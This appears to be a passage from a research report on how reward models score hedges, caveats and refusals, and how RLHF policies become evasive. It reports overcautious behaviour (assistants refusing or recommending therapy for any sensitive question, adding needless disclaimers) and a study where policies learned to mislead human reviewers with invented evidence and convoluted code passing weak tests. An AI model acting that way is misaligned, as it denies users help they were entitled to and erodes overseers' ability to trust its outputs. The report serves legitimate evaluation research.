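Using a larger model doesn't reliably help either. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges of various sizes read worked solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required calculation. The judges passed between 78% and 99% of these solutions, and the largest, with 26 billion parameters, passed 95%. But the researchers had asked the judges to decide whether the answer followed, not whether the solution showed every step. Passing a solution is reasonable under that instruction if a reader can work out the missing calculation from the rest. The researchers say a fair test of omission blindness would need to tell judges explicitly to check that every step is present, and to include solutions with known errors.

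## Testing how a critic scores hedges, caveats and refusals

Deleting facts from an answer shows whether a critic notices omissions, but an answer can also include every fact and hedge all of them. Testing how a critic scores such hedging means changing an answer's tone while keeping its content fixed.

### The order a good critic should give

Fein and colleagues expect a reward model that can tell right answers from wrong ones to rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last.

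*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that helps to justify this order. Participants tried to name the capitals of obscure countries with help from an imaginary AI agent. They saw only the opening of each reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up. After a plain or confident opening, nearly 90% relied on the agent. After a hedged opening, about 90% chose to look the answer up. So hedging a correct answer leads readers to spend some time checking it, while they will probably believe a wrong answer stated plainly.

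Confident errors also did more lasting damage than hedged correct answers. In two further versions, participants saw complete answers over 50 rounds, and the agent used the wrong tone five times in the first 20. In the later rounds, when its tone was reliable again, participants made the right choice 86% of the time if those five answers had been confident but wrong, and 98% of the time if they had been correct but hedged. Each group had only 25 people, so these figures are rough.

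Fein and colleagues' order allows ties, so a critic that ignores tone would satisfy it. Such a critic would neither discourage nor encourage honest hedges. A developer who wants the policy to express doubt needs a critic that scores the hedged wrong answer strictly above the unhedged one. The order also depends on the question having a settled answer. For the obscure herbal remedy, "nobody knows whether that's safe" is the correct answer and should rank highest.

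### Where a refusal belongs

This order leaves out refusals. A refusal usually belongs below a hedged correct answer, which gives the reader something useful, and above a hedged wrong answer, which may mislead them. This can change depending on how much harm an error could do. A wrong guess at a film title does little harm if it is labelled as a guess, so it may be no worse than a refusal. But a refusal is much better than telling someone on warfarin that ibuprofen is "probably fine", because that answer could harm them.

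The distance between the scores matters as well as their order because, like the earlier penalties for wrong answers, it sets how sure the policy must be before answering beats refusing. With 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the threshold is 50% if a refusal scores 5, 90% if it scores 9 and 10% if it scores 1, although refusal has the same place in the order each time. In general, the threshold is

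(refusal score − wrong score) / (correct score − wrong score)

A tester can calculate this threshold from average scores and compare it with the confidence the subject requires. A threshold of 90% might suit drug interactions, but it would make a policy useless for identifying films.

### Building the test

The tester starts with a correct and a wrong version of each answer, then changes the tone of both. In the warfarin example, the wrong version could give the limit as eight tablets instead of four.

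| Version | Wording | Desired score if the limit is right | Desired score if the limit is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Take no more than four tablets a day if you need it for longer than a few days." | Highest | Lowest |
| Hedged | "I'm not sure, but I think the limit is four tablets a day if you need it for longer than a few days." | A little below plain | Above plain |
| Needless caveat | The plain answer, then "Everyone is different, and this is not medical advice." | A little below plain | No higher than plain |
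| Both-sides ending | The plain answer, then "Some people are happy with this limit and others aren't, so it's a personal choice." | Below plain, because the limit isn't a matter of taste | No higher than plain |
| Refusal | "I can't advise on combining medicines. Please ask a pharmacist." | Below the hedged correct answer | Above the hedged wrong answer |

Each version needs several wordings, in case the critic's score depends on one particular phrase. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a study of prompted judges, sampled from the 20 hedges that language models produce most often, in proportion to their frequency.

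Tests should also control for length, especially when they measure caveats, because an added sentence can change the score regardless of its content. Fein and colleagues tested this by having a language model rewrite correct solutions to school maths problems at nearly three times the length. One recent reward model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, scored the correct solution above a wrong one 81% of the time before the rewrite and only 56% after it. For an older model, DeBERTa, the figure rose from 50% to 84%. To control for length, a tester can add a neutral sentence of the same length as the caveat to another copy of the answer, then subtract the change in score it causes from the change the caveat causes.

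The test should also include caveats that the reader needs and questions with no settled answer. Without them, a critic that marked down every caveat and every hedge could look almost perfect.

Here are some invented average scores out of 10:

| Version | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Hedged | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Needless caveat | 7.8 | 6.1 |
| Both-sides ending | 7.0 | 5.4 |
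| Refusal | 3.0 | 3.0 |

This critic values being right at 2 points, the gap between the two plain answers. A hedge on the right answer costs 2.5 points, or 1.25 times as much, so the critic would rather the policy be plainly wrong than hesitantly right. A needless caveat costs only a tenth of the value of being right, and a both-sides ending costs half. The refusal threshold is below zero, which means that any guess scores better on average than a refusal. (The cost of hedging a right answer is also the h in the earlier condition for when hedging pays.)

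Averages can hide variation, so the tester should also report how often each step of the order fails on individual questions. The tester should also report how often the critic scores the right answer above the plain wrong one, both when the right answer is plain and when it is hedged. The drop between these two rates shows how often tone outweighs correctness in the critic's scores.

### Five reward models that disliked hedges

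Fein and colleagues ran the hedging part of this test on about 27,000 multiple-choice questions from four collections, covering school maths, academic subjects, general knowledge and mixed reasoning tasks. A plain answer read "The answer is", followed by the answer, and a hedged one opened with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They tested five reward models. Four were among the best available, and the fifth, DeBERTa, dates from 2023.

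The table shows averages across the four collections. The middle column is the last column plus the average loss that Fein and colleagues report.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Plain right answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 73% | 46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 76% | 53% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 59% | 28% |
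| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 75% | 52% |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 50% | 40% |

A good critic would score close to 100% in all three columns. Hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B led a widely used ranking of reward models at the time, but it scored slightly below chance when the right answer was hedged. DeBERTa scored at chance even without hedges, so its results are weaker evidence of how a competent critic trades correctness for tone.

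The reward models mostly penalised hedges whether or not they could identify the right answer. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged one every time, whether or not it could identify that answer. The one exception among the 20 combinations of model and question collection was AllenAI-Llama-8B on the general-knowledge questions. It scored hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones 63% of the time. It also scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged one 85% of the time when it could identify that answer, but only 24% of the time when it couldn't, which is roughly how a critic should behave.

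Fein and colleagues also added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the right answers and recorded which label each model scored highest. The correlation between that label and whether the model could pick out the right answer was 0.35 for the best model and zero for the worst, so the scores contained only a little information about real uncertainty.

This is strong evidence that critics don't generally reward needless hedging. It is weaker evidence about human reviewers, because people and AI models together curated the 26 million preference pairs behind the Skywork models. The test answers were also very short, and an opening like "I'm not entirely sure" is a large part of a one-line answer. It may affect the score less in several paragraphs of advice.

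### Removing the preference from the critic

Fein and colleagues also found a way to reduce this bias without retraining. A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and typically calculates the score as a weighted sum of them. The researchers averaged the activations for hedged answers, did the same for plain answers to the same questions, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, p, that separates hedged answers from plain ones. For every new answer with activations h, they then subtracted the part that lies along this direction:

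h_new = h − α(p·h)p

Here p has length 1, p·h measures how far the answer lies along the direction, and α sets how much to remove. Suppose a hedged answer measures 3 along the direction, a plain one measures 1, and each unit lowers the score by 2 points. The hedge then lowers the score by 4 points. With α = 1, both answers measure 0 and the 4-point difference disappears, while anything the model represents in other directions stays the same.

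After this change, hedging the right answer altered accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, and in two models accuracy rose slightly. All five models still scored plain right answers higher when they could identify them. When they couldn't, they scored the hedged version higher in 18 of the 20 combinations. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

The change also affected other kinds of answer. On the general test, it switched which answer the reward model preferred in 257 cases. GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, rated the newly preferred answers 3.3 out of 10 for uncertainty, compared with 2.4 for the answers preferred before. Nobody checked whether the extra uncertainty was justified.

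The fix mostly makes the critic neutral about hedges. Afterwards, the critic prefers hedged wrong answers to plain wrong ones 46% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the model, whereas a good critic would prefer them nearly always.

This method also needs adjusting for each model. Completely removing the directions for the confidence labels raised the correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half preserved the correlation in Skywork-Llama-8B.

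Developers who train with the corrected model should also check the size of its scores. In one Skywork model, the correction shrank the average gap between good and bad answers on the general test from 20.2 points to 5.2. This hardly affects which answer scores higher, but unless the developer resets the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, that penalty becomes almost four times as strong relative to the reward.

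Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy against the corrected models. They also tried the method on reward models' preference for answers that agree with the user, but it couldn't reduce agreement with users' mistakes without side effects, such as less agreement when users were right. The method might therefore work poorly on both-sides endings, which depend more on stance than on a few recognisable words.

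### Earlier evidence from annotators and prompted judges

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues had already found that DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, scored hedged replies lower. They tested it on questions about capital cities, paired with replies that stopped before the answer. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

They then looked for the same preference in the datasets used to train the model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. This preference is in the same direction as the model's but far weaker. By the formula that turns scores into probabilities, a gap of 5.9 points corresponds to a 99.7% predicted chance that people pick the plain opening. Replies without an answer are unusual inputs, which may explain some of the difference. On complete answers, DeBERTa lost less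 accuracy to hedging than any other model that Fein and colleagues tested, though its accuracy was low to begin with. The annotators' choices aren't a controlled test, since the hedged answers may have been worse in other ways.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested five prompted judges, all now superseded. In one task, the judge had a reference answer and decided whether another model's answer was correct. In the other, it picked the correct answer from a pair. GPT-4o added hedges to the answers, and people checked that they read naturally. The first two columns of figures below are for correct answers written by GPT-4.

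| Judge | Accepts plain right answer | Accepts hedged right answer | Picks plain right answer over plain wrong one | Picks hedged right answer over plain wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 48% | 77% | 47% |
| Llama-3-70B | 95% | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 83% | 77% | 77% | 58% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 87% | 89% | 93% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 74% | 93% | 88% |

GPT-4-turbo was slightly more likely to accept hedged answers in the first task, including wrong ones, but in the second it marked hedges down, as the other judges did. How a critic scores hedges can therefore depend on the task, so a tester should use the format in which the critic will work.

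The study also counted how many verdicts changed in either direction when hedges were added. This count is worth copying because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the accuracy score. When both answers in a pair were hedged, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, but 22% of its verdicts changed.

Nine people did the first task on a sample of 100 answers, and three of them judged each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. The sample is too small to rule out a difference of a few points, but people clearly didn't react to hedging the way Llama-3-8B or GPT-4o did.

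This seems to conflict with Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers rated unassertive answers poorly. But the crowdworkers rated overall quality, whereas the nine judges had a reference answer and only had to decide whether each answer was correct. People may be able to ignore tone when judging correctness and still dislike hesitant answers when rating overall quality. If so, developers could reduce the bias by collecting separate ratings for correctness.

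### Refusals and disclaimers in human choices

Some evidence on refusals and disclaimers comes from Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They trained small reward models on two collections of human choices between answers. For each collection they trained 25 models, and each pair of answers was in the training data of 20 of them. They then calculated three numbers for each pair:

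- the average probability that models trained on the pair gave to the person's actual choice
- the same average for models that hadn't seen the pair
- the difference between the two, which measures memorisation

A further model estimated how features of the answers, such as refusals and disclaimers, affected each number.

A feature can have a positive effect on one number and a negative effect on another without the reward models favouring it in one case and penalising it in the other. Suppose a person chose an answer with a disclaimer. Reward models that were trained on this choice give it a probability of 0.9, and models that weren't trained on it give it 0.4. The models that hadn't seen the choice lean against the disclaimer, and the others have memorised an exception. The probability from models that hadn't seen the choice matters most for training a policy, because the policy's answers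 will be new to the critic.

Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models were much worse at predicting people's choices when the chosen answer was a refusal. In one collection, PRISM, disclaimers in the chosen answer were associated with much more memorisation. The researchers conclude that reward models naturally learn to favour answers that comply and have to memorise the cases where people preferred a refusal. The disclaimer result fits this, but memorisation alone doesn't show that the models would give new answers lower scores for including disclaimers. In the other collection, a single language model wrote all the answers, and they rarely differed in these features.

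These are only associations, because the researchers didn't add disclaimers to otherwise identical answers. About 60% of the PRISM pairs came from conversations about values or controversial subjects, where a refusal often means declining to give an opinion. A critic might treat a refusal to give a dose limit differently.

The critics' tendency to score refusals low is consistent with the low ratings that crowdworkers gave refusals in Hosking and colleagues' study. It is less clear whether critics treat caveats the same way. A caveat can look conscientious, so a critic could score "I'm not sure" low and still score "consult your doctor" high. A rubric can also award points directly for a disclaimer. The caveat rows of the test would show whether a critic scores caveats differently from expressions of uncertainty.

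### How training data can change a critic's taste

A little new training data can also change how a critic scores hedging. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, the reward model that became more favourable to hedged answers was Skywork-Llama-8B, which preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged ones about 95% of the time in Fein and colleagues' test. The new training was one pass through 1,000 pairs of medical answers. Both answers in each pair gave sound advice, and the researchers labelled the more polite one as preferred.

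The preference pairs were meant to teach politeness, but the politer answers were also 29% longer, contained 37% more hedging words and tended to be less specific. In one pair, someone asks about headaches that come on every afternoon at work. The preferred answer sympathises, suggests water and breaks, and recommends a doctor if the headaches persist. The rejected answer gives similar advice but also names two possible causes, caffeine withdrawal and eye strain. Pairs like this could teach a critic to prefer a warm answer that leaves out useful information.

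The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the hedges. The researchers measured a correlation across pairs of sound and harmful advice, and training also reduced the sound advice's average lead from 37 points to 3, so minor features of the wording could have more influence on the scores. After training, the model scored the harmful advice higher in 9.5% of pairs, compared with none before. The researchers suggest that hedging may be part of the reason, since the harmful answers contained more hedges on average.

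Skywork-Llama-8B strongly penalised hedges in answers to short factual questions, but before the extra training, its preferences between these longer answers barely correlated with hedging. It may penalise an opening admission of doubt but not words like "usually" spread through a page of advice. A tester should therefore include answers of the length and type the policy will write, and repeat the test whenever the critic is retrained.

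## What policies learn when trained against these critics

A policy may not learn to hedge or leave things out even if its critic rewards this, because it may never produce the answers that the critic overrates, or the penalty for drifting from its starting point may stop it from shifting towards them. Few published studies have tested this by training a policy against a critic fitted to human judgements. Two of the cases below did, one with an assistant that the AI company Anthropic trained in 2022 and the other in a set of question-answering experiments from 2024. The other two main cases used a prompted judge and a fixed formula instead, so they show how policies respond to a flawed reward, but not whether people's ratings create the flaw.

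### What to record during training

The tester should put the same questions to saved copies of the policy from before, during and after training, with the instructions it will have in use. These measures cover the main ways in which it could become evasive:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a change can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | Split each answer into separate factual claims and count them | A fall means the policy says less |
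| Claim precision | Correct claims in all the answers, divided by all claims | A rise means a smaller share of the claims is false |
| Correct claims per answer | Claims per answer times claim precision | A fall means true content disappeared along with false |
| Coverage of required facts | Share of the facts on a list, written in advance, that the answers contain | A fall means the lost content mattered |
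| Refusals | Share of replies that decline to answer | A rise may be caution or evasion, depending on the questions |
| Caveats | Share of answers with a needless caveat, and share with a needed one | A rise in needless caveats means padding |
| Hedges | Share of right answers with a hedge, and share of wrong answers with one | Useful hedging rises mainly on wrong answers |
| Cut-off replies | Share of replies that reach the length limit | A rise can make answers disappear for a technical reason |

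Claim precision needs to be pooled, meaning all correct claims divided by all claims. If one answer makes 20 claims, 10 of them correct, and another makes 2, both correct, pooled precision is 12/22, or 55%. Multiplying that by the average of 11 claims per answer gives the correct figure of 6 correct claims per answer. Averaging the two answers' separate precisions gives 75%, which would wrongly give 8.25. The tester should count refusals as answers with no claims, but also report the figures without refusals. Otherwise a policy that refuses a third of the questions looks the same as one that shortens every answer by a third.

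A policy can also raise the number of correct claims by adding trivial ones. Measuring coverage of required facts guards against this, because adding other true claims to an answer about warfarin doesn't make up for omitting the limit of four tablets.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to measure refusals and caveats. The study had models translate and summarise Swiss court rulings, most of them about sexual offences. Three language models prompted as judges then assessed whether each reply declined the task for reasons of content or ethics and, separately, whether it did the task but added a warning about the content. The majority answer became the label. Agreement between the judges was almost perfect on refusals (0.98 out of 1) and fairly good on disclaimers (0.75 to 0.80).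 Gemma 4 refused only 0.2% of translations but added a disclaimer to 26.5% of them, so its results would have looked nearly perfect if the study had counted only refusals.

Wuhrmann and colleagues ran every prompt three times, because about 27% of the variation in the models' behaviour came from chance in sampling the replies. They also tried to measure whether models had sanitised the content, but their judges couldn't score this consistently. Sanitising is the closest of their measures to omission, which is another reason to check for omissions against a list of facts. Every disclaimer in a court translation is unwanted, but someone testing medical answers also has to ask the judges whether the reader needs the caveat.

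### Whether hedges fall on the wrong answers

More hedging is welcome if the new hedges fall on wrong answers. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) show how to check this in *Wrong with Confidence*. They asked five models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail removed. Two raters split the answers roughly in half and coded each one as hedged, plain or assertive. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge was some evidence of error, but the models gave about three-quarters of their wrong answers without one.

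The AUROC measures how well hedging separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is more hedged than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than chance. Sadi and colleagues found 0.56. If answers are coded only as hedged or not hedged, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the hedging rates (the rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones).

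Suppose a policy gets half its answers wrong. Before training, it hedges 25% of the wrong answers and 11% of the right ones. After training, it hedges 37.5% of all its answers. If it now hedges 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, the AUROC for predicting errors from hedges has risen from 0.57 to 0.73, and the policy has become more honest. If it hedges right and wrong answers equally often, the AUROC has fallen to 0.5 and the policy has only become vaguer.

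Raters can also agree with each other and still be wrong, as Sadi and colleagues found. When a question lacked a key detail, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. Both raters marked many of these replies as incorrect answers, although the rubric called for a separate label. The researchers recoded 247 replies, all but nine of them to questions that lacked a detail. A tester who made the same mistake would count a sensible clarifying question as an error.

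### Shorter answers that were not evasive

Shorter replies don't by themselves show that a policy has become evasive. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trained an agent to protect its user's private information in dealings with others, and measured its replies at eight points during training. The average reply shrank from 113 words to 92, which could mean that the agent was protecting information by saying nothing useful. To check this, the paper counted suspected evasions, defined as replies that leaked nothing but scored 0.33 or less for usefulness. These rose from 0.3% to 1.4% of replies.

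Meanwhile, the average usefulness of the other replies rose from 0.538 to 0.607. Setting aside another 1.1% of replies, even completely useless ones, would have raised that average by only about 0.006, so most of the improvement was real. The worrying pattern did appear in a comparison model, whose median reply fell from 116 words to 62 and whose usefulness fell by 7 or 8 percentage points.

### Anthropic's evasive assistant

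*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest published case of human ratings leading to an evasive policy. The team trained a reward model on two sets of comparisons by crowdworkers. In the first, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the second, they tried to provoke the assistant into harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two, and training treated the other reply as the better one.

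Early in the project, many of the resulting policies gave "the same exaggerated responses to all remotely sensitive questions". For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. A reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score on a harmful request, and learning to recognise such requests is easier than learning to be helpful. Consistent with this explanation, the policy scored near the top of the human comparison data's range on harmful requests, while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary.

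Reward models trained only on harm comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the reply that people found more helpful, which suggests they had learned to favour unhelpful replies. Training a policy against such a model would tend to reward it for being unhelpful. Adding helpfulness comparisons to the training data mostly corrected the reward models' bias, especially in larger models.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) explained evasiveness more bluntly, saying that it "was rewarded as a response to harmful inputs by our crowdworkers". The main text says the crowdworkers had to choose the more harmless reply, which probably produced a lot of data favouring evasion. The April paper instead describes asking them for the more harmful reply, and a footnote in *Constitutional AI* says this may also have been a cause.

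Under either instruction, a flat refusal ranks above any reply that contains some harm, and explaining the refusal doesn't raise its rank. Asking for the more harmful reply also meant that crowdworkers kept steering conversations towards worse behaviour, so the assistant could learn from the data what to avoid but had few examples of good replies to harmful requests.

This is good evidence that human judgements can produce an evasive policy, but it doesn't show that people punish visible errors more than omissions. In that half of the data, the crowdworkers were judging harm, and a reply couldn't be rated lower for being unhelpful. The instructions had therefore set the penalty for omission in the earlier formula to zero. This is much like the cause that Ouyang and colleagues suspected behind InstructGPT's hedging, an instruction that rewarded one virtue without also rewarding the one that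 balances it. Neither of Anthropic's papers reports how often the assistant was evasive before and after training, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The evasiveness also spread beyond what the crowdworkers had rewarded. According to a policy memo from Anthropic, crowdworkers often reward evasive responses to "unethical requests", but a user who complains about a bad day has not made one. Tests should therefore include harmless questions on sensitive subjects, because a policy may learn to avoid the whole subject.

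### What Anthropic changed

Bai and colleagues first tried using more prompts about ordinary tasks in the last step of training, which they say partly solved the problem. By changing the share of these prompts, they could produce models that avoided every sensitive subject or models that nearly always engaged. They also planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply to a harmful request instead of the worst.

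*Constitutional AI* replaced human judgements of harm with an AI model's judgements in training. First, a model drafted replies to harmful requests, criticised them against written principles and revised them. The researchers trained a new model on the revisions. Next, an AI model compared pairs of replies for harmfulness, following one of 16 principles each time. The researchers then trained the critic, a new reward model, on these 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

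Bai and colleagues report that the resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive" and usually explained its objections. They give sample replies but no count. They had also improved the underlying model and added the stage of criticism and revision, so the result doesn't show how much of the change came from replacing the human judgements.

When the researchers tested the finished models, they this time told crowdworkers that, of two equally harmless replies, they should prefer the one that explained the problem to the one that avoided it. An assistant trained on the old human data then scored worse on harmlessness late in training. The researchers suspect that it was becoming more evasive, which the new instruction penalised. Adding one sentence to the instructions may therefore be enough to reverse a preference for evasion, although the researchers had also switched to a different pool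 of crowdworkers. They used the new ratings only for testing, so they didn't show that a critic trained on such ratings would prevent evasiveness.

Training the new assistant for too long caused a different fault. It became harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurance to most of its replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it clearly said that they aren't, but then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." A tester who recorded only refusals would have seen an improvement and missed the added reassurance.

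Bai and colleagues reduced this by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and by weakening the AI model's preferences. When that model reasoned before comparing two replies, it usually gave its choice a probability close to 100%, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the formula for training a reward model, a 99% preference corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points between the two replies' rewards, and a 60% preference to a gap of only 0.4. The limit therefore left the policy with much less to gain from an extreme reply.

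### Errors that became harder to see

A policy can reduce its visible errors without leaving anything out, by making the errors harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which this seems to have happened. In the question-answering task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and another on users' general preferences between chatbots. A programming task had too few human ratings to train a critic, so the policy was rewarded when a program passed its two simplest tests. This imitated reviewers, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program.

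People then judged answers from before and after training, with 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program.

| Source of the reward | Rise in answers that people approved | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on verdicts about arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% |
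| Two simplest tests of each program | 14.3 points | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The answers were barely more accurate after training. The question-answering policy learned to support wrong answers with plausible invented evidence, such as statistics, and with arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Wrong programs became more convoluted, with fewer helper functions, and still passed the tests reviewers wrote.

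The earlier formula treats the critic's chance of catching a false claim as fixed, but a policy can lower that chance by learning to disguise its errors. In the experiment with verdicts about arguments, reviewers rejected 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards. If a critic caught false claims at those rates, noticed 10% of omissions, and had the earlier penalties and the half-point bonus for correct claims, the confidence needed to state a claim would fall from 0.50 to 0.35. Learning to disguise errors therefore weakens the incentive to leave things out, and may make a policy bolder instead of more evasive.

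Other researchers later examined Wen and colleagues' code and found serious problems with the training. The reward models had to score arguments about a text they couldn't see. The policy saw only the beginning of the text, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to settle the question, so it had little choice but to guess and then sound convincing. The researchers repeated the experiment with general chatbot preferences, this time giving both models the full text, using a newer policy and asking it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared. When they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern still didn't return.

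Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the text from the reward model to imitate reviewers with no time to check a long document. Their critics didn't repeat the part with human reviewers or retrain the programming policy, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also lost part of their text. So the experiments show that people accepted more wrong answers after this training, but ordinary RLHF may not have the same effect. The experiments are also a poor test of evasiveness, because the question-answering policy had to choose one of two answers and couldn't gain anything by saying less.

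### When every claim has to be correct

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest figures on lost content. The critic was GPT-OSS-120B, prompted to act as a judge and not trained on human ratings for the task. It split each long answer into claims and checked them against reference documents. An answer scored 1 if the documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise, so adding even a nearly certain claim lowered the answer's chance of passing.

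The judge also subtracted up to 0.2 points from answers with little detail. Adding detail therefore raised the expected score only if it reduced the chance of passing by less than 20 percentage points. The researchers had removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which could have helped preserve longer answers. Disclaimers did not lower the score, because the judge's instructions classed them as sentences that need no evidence.

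Wang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, in two ways. In one, the judge checked only the final answer. In the other, the model also summarised its reasoning and the judge checked the summary. On FactScore, a test of long factual answers written from memory, Qwen3-4B changed as follows:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Claims per answer | Claim precision | Correct claims per answer | False claims per answer | Answers with no false claim |
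|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 11.8 | 5.0% |
| Trained without checks on reasoning | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 | 2.5 | 44.0% |
| Trained with summarised reasoning | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 | 1.9 | 44.2% |

The two trained versions have the same share of answers with no false claim. The version trained without checks on its reasoning made over two fifths fewer correct claims than the original model, so part of its higher precision came from saying less. The version with summarised reasoning made half as many claims in total as the original model but a larger number of correct ones, so it must also have replaced some false claims with true ones or stated facts that the original model had left out.

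This doesn't establish that checking a summary of the reasoning prevents omissions. The test had only 100 questions, and the researchers don't give margins of error. In the other results, correct claims fell with or without the summary:

| Model and test | Correct claims before training | After, without checks on reasoning | After, with summarised reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 | 10.8 | 14.3 |
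| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 7.1 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| MiMo-7B, FactScore | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7 | 14.4 | 14.5 |
| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 12.1 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

The loss is clearest on LongFact, where 90% of Qwen3-4B's claims were already correct before training. Without checks on its reasoning, the trained model made 9.5 fewer correct claims per answer and 1.9 fewer false ones. The study didn't measure coverage of required facts, so some of the lost claims may have been trivial. An all-or-nothing reward doesn't always cause this loss. Chen, Asai and colleagues used one but kept the penalty for drifting, and they saw almost no loss of correct claims.

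The figures for answers with no false claims include refusals, because an answer without any claims counted as correct. When Wang and colleagues checked the FactScore replies by hand, the trained Qwen3-4B models were refusing about 30% of the questions. If all of these refusals counted as correct, they made up about two thirds of the 44% of replies that passed, and only about one in five of the questions the models did answer got an answer free of false claims, which is still better than 5%.

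Refusals lower the average number of claims too. Leaving them out, the version trained without checks on its reasoning made about 3.9 correct claims per answer, compared with 4.8 before training. Much of the lost content on this test may therefore have come from questions the model no longer answered at all. (These are rough figures, as the researchers don't give separate refusal rates for the two versions.)

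### Caution came before knowledge

Wang and colleagues also trained the models on short questions, replacing the judge with a fixed rule that gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. During the first 40 steps, MiMo-7B's rate of wrong answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell steeply while its accuracy barely rose. Accuracy started to climb only after the rate of wrong answers had levelled off. The researchers conclude that a model learns to decline questions much faster than it learns to answer them correctly. A tester who looked only at an early copy of the policy could therefore overestimate how evasive training would make it. Testing only the final copy could miss that most of the early improvement was refusal.

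This rule makes a guess worthwhile only when it is more than 10% likely to be right. On SimpleQA, a much harder set of questions, Qwen3-4B was right on under 4% of the questions it tried before training. After training without checks on reasoning, it tried far fewer and was right on about 12% of them, just above the threshold. Its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0% of all questions, and its correct answers fell from 2.7% to 0.7%. Here the policy learned the behaviour the reward favoured, and most users would probably welcome having far fewer wrong answers in return for losing some correct ones.

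The refusals also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training questions came with an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question has no answer. When the researchers tested the model without the instruction, it failed to recognise any of the unanswerable questions. A refusal rate measured with one set of instructions may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate with another set.

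Wang and colleagues report that very short answers were a common failure in their experiments, and they tried two other ways to prevent them. In the first, a judge compared each answer with one from the untrained model, and the policy earned a point if its answer was more informative. The number of claims hardly rose. The researchers had told the judge to ignore accuracy, but they suspect it still preferred the shorter answers because the untrained model's long ones contained so many falsehoods.

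The second method rewarded the policy for making as many claims as the untrained model. This lengthened the answers late in training but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods on all three tests. The untrained model made 11.8 false claims per answer on FactScore, so matching its number of claims was a poor target. Neither method specifically rewarded true and relevant detail.

### Longer answers that never reached a conclusion

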